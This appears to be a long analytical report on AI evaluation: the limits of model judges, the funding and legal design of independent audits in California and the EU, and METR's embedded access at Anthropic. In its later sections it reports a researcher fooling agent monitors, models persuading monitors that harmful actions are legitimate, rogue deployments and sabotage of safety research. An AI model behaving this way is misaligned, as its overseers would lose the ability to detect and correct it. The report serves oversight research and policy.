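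Without a correction, a weaker judge can rank strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the remaining 20, A gets 10 right and B gets 15. On those 20, the judge marks every correct answer wrong and every wrong answer correct. It therefore scores A at 90 and B at 85, although B answered more questions correctly.

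### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model judge could reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The reduction was less than half in every case except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot responses, the reduction came close to half for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below half even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

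Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain on MMLU slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

These judges are now old, and on MMLU they answered the questions themselves instead of checking another model's reasoning. But the theorem applies to any generation of models, so a newer judge avoids the limit only if it agrees with the human labels more often than the model it grades answers correctly.

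### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge saves few labels if it passes the same errors that the model makes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

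overlap = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, their overlap as measured by CAPA is about 0.46, where 0 means they are no more alike than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives each option, not only its final choice.

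Nine model judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which measured their accuracy independently of the judges. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and generally lower for larger judges.

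In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B 67% correct. On the multiple-choice test, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee neutral grades, because the judge may make similar mistakes to those of the model it grades. However, the study shows only a correlation and cannot establish that similarity causes the higher scores. The medical comparison in *MeditronFO* found no such favoritism between two related models, but the AI analyst in the Hugging Face investigation tended to side with the agents it reviewed.

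On two tests, Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, reports the same pattern across companies. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

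Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models tended to miss the same estimation questions in the same direction. Their errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap.

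### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Even independent models would tend to fail the same hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) accounts for question difficulty when estimating how often models would agree by chance. With this adjustment, the excess agreement found by earlier studies shrinks substantially and becomes slightly negative for some pairs of models.

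However, Jo and colleagues have to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the method misses the shared errors. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared independent. Excess agreement appeared only as they added models from other companies. They say they cannot tell whether the shared errors are absent or hidden by a lack of variety among the models.

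A judge that fails on the same questions as the model it grades will miss the model's errors, whether the two share a blind spot or the questions are simply hard. The cause therefore matters less for deciding how far to trust the judge today than for choosing a remedy. A judge with different training might catch errors that come from a shared blind spot, but hard questions require a more capable judge or a human expert.

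### Panels of judges

Having several models vote would remove many errors if they made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven model families. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three language tests, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct. For k judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes is

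effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On the main test, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
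|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A panel can still help an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best. On the main test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Finding the best judge takes human labels, but once an evaluator has found it, running the other eight as well costs more but adds little or no accuracy.

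Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. When Kohli used human disagreement to adjust for difficulty, the adjustment explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Jo and colleagues' objection still applies, because a question that people agree on may be hard for models.

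Standard ways of weighting the votes closed no more than 11% of that gap. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports a more promising method, which gives less weight to judges that depend heavily on each other or on the model under test. With three judges, this method was more accurate than a majority vote.

### Why a new model needs new labels

An evaluator would save much more by measuring a judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every later model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that makes this possible in principle. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects:

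true score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A score of 60% from this judge therefore corresponds to a true score of 50%, and a score of 30% would mean that the model got nothing right.

The method can be less precise than using no judge when it is used to score a single model. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers and the true score is 50%. The method's margin of error is about ±9 points, compared with ±7 from averaging 200 human labels and ±5.5 from the weighted correction. With this judge, the method is worthwhile only if the evaluator can reuse the labels for other models.

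Reusing one model's correction for another is risky because a judge may find one model's errors easier to spot than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that gives no information and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 when judging one model's answers and 0.18 when judging another's. Applying one correction to both models could produce a confident result in favor of the wrong model. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was about the same for both models.

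An evaluator needs human labels for the new model to check whether an old correction still holds, and collecting them uses up part of the saving. This check is particularly important when the new model is stronger, because a judge that caught obvious mistakes in older models may miss subtler ones.

Fiedler wants evaluators to report J for each model and the difference between models, with confidence intervals for both. Lee and colleagues want the interval around a corrected score to include uncertainty from both the human-labeled sample and the test. Without this information, an overseer can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a more lenient judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of answers.

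### Testing a model stronger than its judges

An overseer without a stronger judge can look for tasks that are easier to check than to do, such as AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, which a program can grade. Dorner and colleagues list such tasks as an exception to their limit, along with tasks with enough data to train a specialized judge.

A general-purpose judge can also gain an advantage from information the model didn't have, such as a PaperBench rubric or, for the agent judges surveyed by You and colleagues, facts it looks up before deciding. The limit still applies unless this information makes the judge right about the answers more often than the model is, and the evaluator has to measure whether it does.

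The theorem assumes that the runs people label are picked at random, but the evaluator can choose them using the judge's verdicts. Suppose again that 1% of runs are harmful and that a judge catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 189 runs in every 10,000. By the standard formula for stratified sampling, the best plan is to use about 23% of the human labels on flagged runs and the rest on runs the judge passed, then weight the results to match the true proportions of flagged and passed runs. Matching the precision of this plan without a judge would take about six times as many labels, compared with 1.7 times for a judge with random selection.

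This gain depends on the judge missing few harmful runs. If the judge caught half of them because it shared the model's blind spots, even the best plan would make labels go only 1.7 times as far. The evaluator can find this weakness only by labeling runs that the judge passed.

If the evaluator has to pick runs at random and the judge is no more accurate than the model, human work remains a large part of the cost. A thousand labels at 15 minutes each take 250 hours, and halving that leaves 125. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and 125 hours of labelling would occupy four experts full time for that long.

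These calculations assume that the experts are right. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to any imperfect grader, including poorly instructed human workers. If a model becomes better at a task than the available experts, and checking its work is no easier than doing it, buying more expert labels won't provide a reliable standard. The overseer would need another way to establish the right answer, such as an experiment or a formal proof.

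## Who would carry out and pay for mandatory evaluation in California and the EU

A law that requires outside evaluation has to settle who is qualified to do it, who picks the evaluator and who pays. California has passed a law for approving evaluators, but the law doesn't require any company to hire one. The EU requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and mostly lets those companies choose the evaluators.

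### What California's SB 813 does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026. The law creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has found to be expert at assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. An auditor can be a company, a nonprofit, a university or an individual.

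Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the approval criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria.

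California's signed law sets no date for approving the first verifier, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes 2028 as the deadline for certifying verifiers. The first annual report from a verifier approved on January 1, 2028 would be due in January 2029 at the earliest.

Developers do not have to use a verifier to build or run an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The law also gives verifiers no right to see a company's models or records, so they have to negotiate access in each contract.

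An earlier draft gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each draft. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. A lenient audit therefore can't protect a company from a lawsuit, but companies also have less reason to pay for a strict one.

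A companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), unregistered auditors may not carry out "covered" audits after that date. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could do much of that work by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing the model.

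The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

### Who pays the verifier

SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay the verifier at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. When deciding whether to approve a verifier, the agency must consider whether the verifier manages conflicts of interest and is free from the company's control. Conflicts that impair a verifier's independence count toward suspending it.

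These rules prevent a company from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but the company can still hire a different verifier the next year. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from five clients that pay equal fees. If a harsh report drives one away, the verifier loses $2 million a year, even though no contract tied its fee to the result.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". Her account appears in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. METR's investigators felt the same pressure even though OpenAI wasn't paying them, so fees aren't its only source.

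### Why California has approved evaluators before requiring evaluation

Several earlier California bills would have required audits, but in each case legislators removed the requirement or the bill failed. The best known is SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*, the bill's supporters dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns.

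Industry groups argued that there was hardly anyone to carry out evaluations. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations that calls the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The groups objected that auditors had no common procedures, no professional rules and too few resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was having no framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 supply part of that framework.

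In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who takes office as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If the legislature acts in 2027, companies could have to hire independent testers before the agency has finished deciding who qualifies.

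Other American proposals would give outside evaluators more access than SB 813 would. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires annual outside audits of large developers and entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need. The governor had indicated that he would sign it. In Congress, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and show it unredacted records. Under both proposals, the auditor or verifier would mainly check whether the developer complies with the law and its own safety plan, which takes less testing than finding out what a model can do.

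### What the EU requires of the most capable models

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

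Companies can sign the July 2025 Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model, although the Act itself does not require independent testing. They can go without independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

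The second exception could excuse many companies if there are as few auditors as the Californian industry groups say. A public list of approved verifiers would make it harder to claim that none exists. California's approvals have no legal force in Europe, but a company that had hired a verifier in California would find it harder to argue to EU regulators that it couldn't find one.

The code asks that, after release, signatories give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning. This would address two obstacles AISI met, since OpenAI controlled access to the unprotected GPT-6.2 Astra and withheld GPT-5's reasoning.

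Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

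The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include refusing the Commission access. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. METR had no power to fine a company for refusing access in the Hugging Face investigation.

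### Whether Europe can afford to use its powers

A right to inspect a model is of little use without people who can test it. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. Stan adds that Europe appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and help evaluate it, but its members are advisers and do not form a permanent laboratory.

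In 2025, the Commission invited bids from outside technical experts for contracts worth about €9 million. The work includes tests for several kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The table compares that sum with the costs of investigating the Hugging Face incident and the estimated cost of California's registry. The agency that would run the registry provided the estimate, which appears in a California Legislature analysis of a 2025 draft of AB 1405.

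| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| API credits for METR's six-day investigation | $400,000 |
| The same investigation continued for two months | about $4 million |
| Computing for OpenAI's own review | about $7 million |
| The EU's 2025 contracts for technical help | about $10 million |
| California's auditor registry, per year | $5 million to $10 million |

If credits were the only expense, the EU contracts would cover 25 investigations as short as METR's, but only two or three that lasted two months. The contracts also have to pay for building tests, which can cost more than running them. A review like OpenAI's would have left the Commission little money for anything else. The Commission can save money by making companies do more of the testing and checking the results itself, but then it has to decide how much of their work to repeat.

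California's auditor registry would cost an estimated 12 to 25 times as much each year as a six-day investigation. The money would pay for building the website, registering auditors, and handling complaints and enforcement, but not for any investigations. The estimate predates the final version of the law, so the real cost may differ.

Official estimates of what companies would spend are much lower than any of these figures, mainly because they cover different requirements. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission looked at "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The credits for METR's six days were worth roughly 25 to 40 times that total. The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the duties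 for general-purpose models, which EU lawmakers added later.

### Ways to pay for independence

When companies pay evaluators directly, the budget can grow with the work, since a developer that releases ten models can pay for ten evaluations. But an evaluator paid this way has to keep its client happy, as Bauer-Kahan describes.

Donated credits avoid a fee but leave the company in control of the budget. OpenAI was generous to METR's investigators, but it could have refused. An evaluator that relies on credits also needs other funding, because it can't pay salaries with them.

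Paying evaluators from public budgets removes their financial tie to developers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu and published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes one version of this idea. It responds to a June 2026 executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and also decides which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models as third parties. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money.

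Liu considers the extra cost manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff under defense contracts. That covers some fixed costs, but somebody would still have to pay for new tests and for the time of staff who now do other work. The centers would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the government, their main customer, and might hesitate to tell the NSA that its standard was wrong.

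Governments can also charge companies and decide how to spend the money. One draft of SB 813 would have let the state charge verifiers fees to cover its own costs, but the signed law has no such fee. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes a proposed ballot measure that would fund a state AI commission through registration fees and annual payments. The commission would certify independent evaluators and conduct its own audits.

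### A clearing house that assigns evaluators

Under another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), companies would help fund the evaluation system but would not choose their own evaluators. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal body to accredit and oversee auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees into the system, and part of the money would help new auditing firms get started. They compare this with car crash tests and with financial audits, where a board under government oversight supervises the auditors.

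Having a clearing house assign auditors would largely solve the problem of repeat business. In the earlier example, a verifier with five clients risked a fifth of its income by writing a harsh report. With a clearing house, its next job would depend on the body that assigns the work. That body would need to judge auditors by the quality of their reports, or auditors might learn to please it instead.

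If the participating companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a fee of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year, enough to pay for the computing in about a dozen two-month investigations at the same daily cost as METR's six days. But the system is opt-in, and if companies with half the revenue stayed out, the fund would shrink to $25 million or the others would have to pay twice as much. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to stay out. Congress could make joining a condition of something companies want, such as government contracts, or make the fee compulsory.

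A clearing house also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only two organizations can test a model's hacking ability, random assignment gives little protection from either one's habits or mistakes. The assigned evaluator also needs the right to see the model. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls for public or pooled funding and would require developers to give evaluators access to their most capable models and an unredacted risk report. Some companies already give evaluators access voluntarily, but they can withdraw it.

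### The burden on small developers

An evaluation costs about the same whether the developer is large or small, so mandatory evaluation burdens small developers most. A $400,000 evaluation would cost 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 8% for one that earns $5 million. A $4 million evaluation would cost the first company 0.8% of its annual revenue and the second 80%, and the second would probably give up or sell itself to a larger competitor.

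Lawmakers can spare small developers by limiting the duties to the largest ones, and several have. SB 53's drafters raised the revenue at which its heaviest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, and the Illinois audit requirement uses the same figure. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a similar effect, because few small companies can pay for that much training. The objection about small developers therefore applies much more strongly to the recommendation that *all* AI companies in California undergo independent testing than to existing laws.

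Every threshold misses some risks. A company can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it has $500 million in revenue. A computing threshold covers that company but becomes less suitable as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a developer could reach it after two years with about a ninth of the operations. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and add individual models that fall below it. California could similarly exempt small companies in general but require an evaluation when one builds an unusually capable model. The state or a shared fund could then pay, since the public would benefit from the test and the company might be unable to afford it.

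### Rules that wait for cheap software

Lawmakers worry that regulating too early burdens companies before anyone understands the risks, and that regulating too late allows preventable harm. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier suggest limiting the burden by passing a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. They expect AI systems to take over many of the tasks that make regulation expensive, so the rule would become cheaper to follow as AI improved. Small companies would gain most, because large ones can already afford compliance departments.

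A clause of this kind might make testing mandatory 90 days after a state agency finds that commercially available software can check compliance for no more than $10,000 per model. To exclude cheap but inaccurate tools, the clause could also require that the software miss no more than 1% of violations and wrongly flag no more than 1% of compliant models.

The agency would then have to measure those error rates. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of violations, the agency would have to test it on about 300 known violations, and the software would have to catch them all. For a duty to publish a safety plan with certain contents, officials could write 300 faulty plans in a few weeks. For a duty to find hidden dangerous behavior, they would need hundreds of models with known hidden problems. AuditBench has only 56, and even with a helpful tool, its AI investigator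 identified the hidden problem in 58% of attempts. A clause that required a 99% detection rate would keep the duty from taking effect for as long as tools stayed near 58%.

The main objection to the proposal is that the duties that matter most for safety are the hardest to automate, so they would take effect last, and a dangerous model could arrive before a tool able to check it. O'Keefe and Frazier can answer that the same progress that makes models dangerous also improves the tools. That is likely for paperwork but less certain for judging the newest models, because of the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for judges no more accurate than the model they grade.

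The clause would also give some people a reason to delay. AI companies have the best models for building compliance tools, and a company that dislikes a rule could decline to build or sell one. An agency under political pressure could refuse to declare a tool good enough. It could also approve software that worked well on last year's models but misses the subtler problems of new ones, which would let companies comply by passing a cheap but uninformative check.

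Lawmakers could reduce these risks by applying the condition separately to each duty. Filing reports and keeping records could wait for cheap software, since a delay there does limited harm. Testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities could start at once for the few companies above the threshold, with people doing what software can't. For the duties in between, a rule could take effect when the software is ready or on January 1, 2029, whichever comes first. Developers would then have a reason to get the tools built before that date, since they would otherwise have to pay human evaluators.

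## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and whether money is the main constraint

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's, without waiting for a law to require it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wants every leading AI company to do the same.

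The arrangement helps in judging how much money matters, because METR, the first evaluator to get this access, had just raised about $71 million but could not have bought the access.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff see, including how the company trains its models and how its safeguards perform. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working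 on the same risks.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, and so far only METR's team is at the third.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic chooses to provide for one narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Its own analysis, without approval, though Anthropic can have certain kinds of information removed |
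| 3 | About as much as an employee | The same as at level 2 |

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it has the final say on whether a passage contains information it is allowed to remove. METR can then state what access and information it had, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

Some information stays off limits to evaluators, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak something by accident. This worry is reasonable, given that METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

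Anthropic also considers architecture mostly irrelevant to risk, but METR's earlier work suggests otherwise. In a 2026 study of four companies, METR relied on information about architecture to conclude that the most capable models couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. That was a main reason to think people could catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. Anthropic says it can approve exceptions when architecture matters, so METR would have to ask for one to check whether its conclusion still holds.

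The team works under an enforceable contract, which might keep Anthropic from suddenly ending the team's access. But Anthropic calls the arrangement voluntary, and no law requires the company to renew it.

### What access has revealed so far

One of METR's most useful findings about Anthropic cost very little. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehavior. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR believes that monitors with access to the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find the same attack very hard.

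At TasteVal's salary rate, three weeks of work cost about $14,000, less than 4% of the value of the credits METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. The test would have been impossible without Anthropic's permission, whatever the budget. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses during a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

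For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the internal models of four companies, including Anthropic. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR writes that the companies gave it enough access to put this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

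METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was less reassuring. Anthropic had concluded in an August risk report that, as of July 15, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they did not believe that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about the next model, which will probably be more capable.

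One weakness was a test of how well a model can conceal its actions, which Anthropic used to estimate whether the model could get past internal monitoring. According to 春夏冬, the test left out some methods, such as convincing a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models later used such methods in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved a kind of serious misbehavior that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

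The reviewers had seen examples of worrying behavior, and of how the monitoring responded, that Anthropic left out of the public report. These examples led them to believe that the risk of AI sabotaging safety research was greater, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

Jurkovic and colleagues did this work without the new access, relying only on Anthropic's internal report, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part, but did neither. Even evaluators with weak formal rights can therefore publish criticism. But the review agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so it's poor evidence of how the company would treat a review that disagreed.

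In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had much more access for this assessment. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, a broader right than the one it announced in October, so this assessment may have had separate terms.

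Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure outside access produces useful results. The November assessment illustrates the title's distinction, since METR had the access to reach its own judgment but readers don't have the evidence to check it. METR says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore can't give a second opinion on the evidence where one would be most valuable.

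### Gaps that money could have closed

The table sets out the main gaps in METR's reviews of October and November.

| Gap | What money could buy | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The October review relied only on Anthropic's own report | Researchers and time for independent tests | Access to models and internal records |
| The monitoring needed a test from start to finish | A few weeks of skilled work | Permission to attack Anthropic's systems |
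| The concealment test left out ways of persuading a monitor | New test tasks | Evidence that the results hold in real use |
| Anthropic withheld or removed evidence | Nothing | Anthropic's consent or a legal duty to publish |
| Nobody has a reliable way to detect misalignment | More research | A scientific advance |

Money would have helped with the first three, and METR probably had enough of it. Six people working for two months would cost about $250,000 at TasteVal's salary rate, or 0.35% of the $71 million. Adding $400,000 in credits would keep the total below 1%. METR may not have had six suitable people free, but cost is unlikely to have stopped it from doing a deeper review.

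### The case that access, authority and science matter more

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mostly for reasons that more money wouldn't change. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. If Anthropic ignores METR's advice to test its monitoring, METR can only complain in public. Gyges adds that METR's staff know they could lose their access if they don't "play nice".

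Gyges also objects to METR's ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to turn down the audit.

The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it does accept free tokens, which are the companies' main product. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organization that METR grew out of, as well as a program at RAND, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach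 METR but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of that total.

These ties are a conflict of interest, but they don't show that METR's findings are biased. The October review criticized Anthropic's methods, its monitoring and its decision to withhold evidence, which would be surprising from an evaluator that served Anthropic's interests. A milder bias is harder to rule out, because METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted that their wish to keep companies cooperative had affected some judgment calls, and the November redactions make such calls difficult to check.

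METR responds to doubts about its independence mainly through disclosure. It reports its social ties, and its agreement for the November assessment let it say whether Anthropic had removed anything its findings depended on. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older forum post, quotes METR as saying that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". This answers the charge that METR exaggerates its importance, but it also supports Gyges's view that METR is not comparable to a bank supervisor, at least as METR described itself then.

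Anthropic's own standard is that independent evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, and METR says it uses tokens from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. METR could survive without Anthropic, but some of its work would be much harder.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR's right to publish without approval partly addresses Gyges's point, since Anthropic can no longer suppress a whole report from the embedded team. But that right doesn't give METR any authority over what Anthropic does next.

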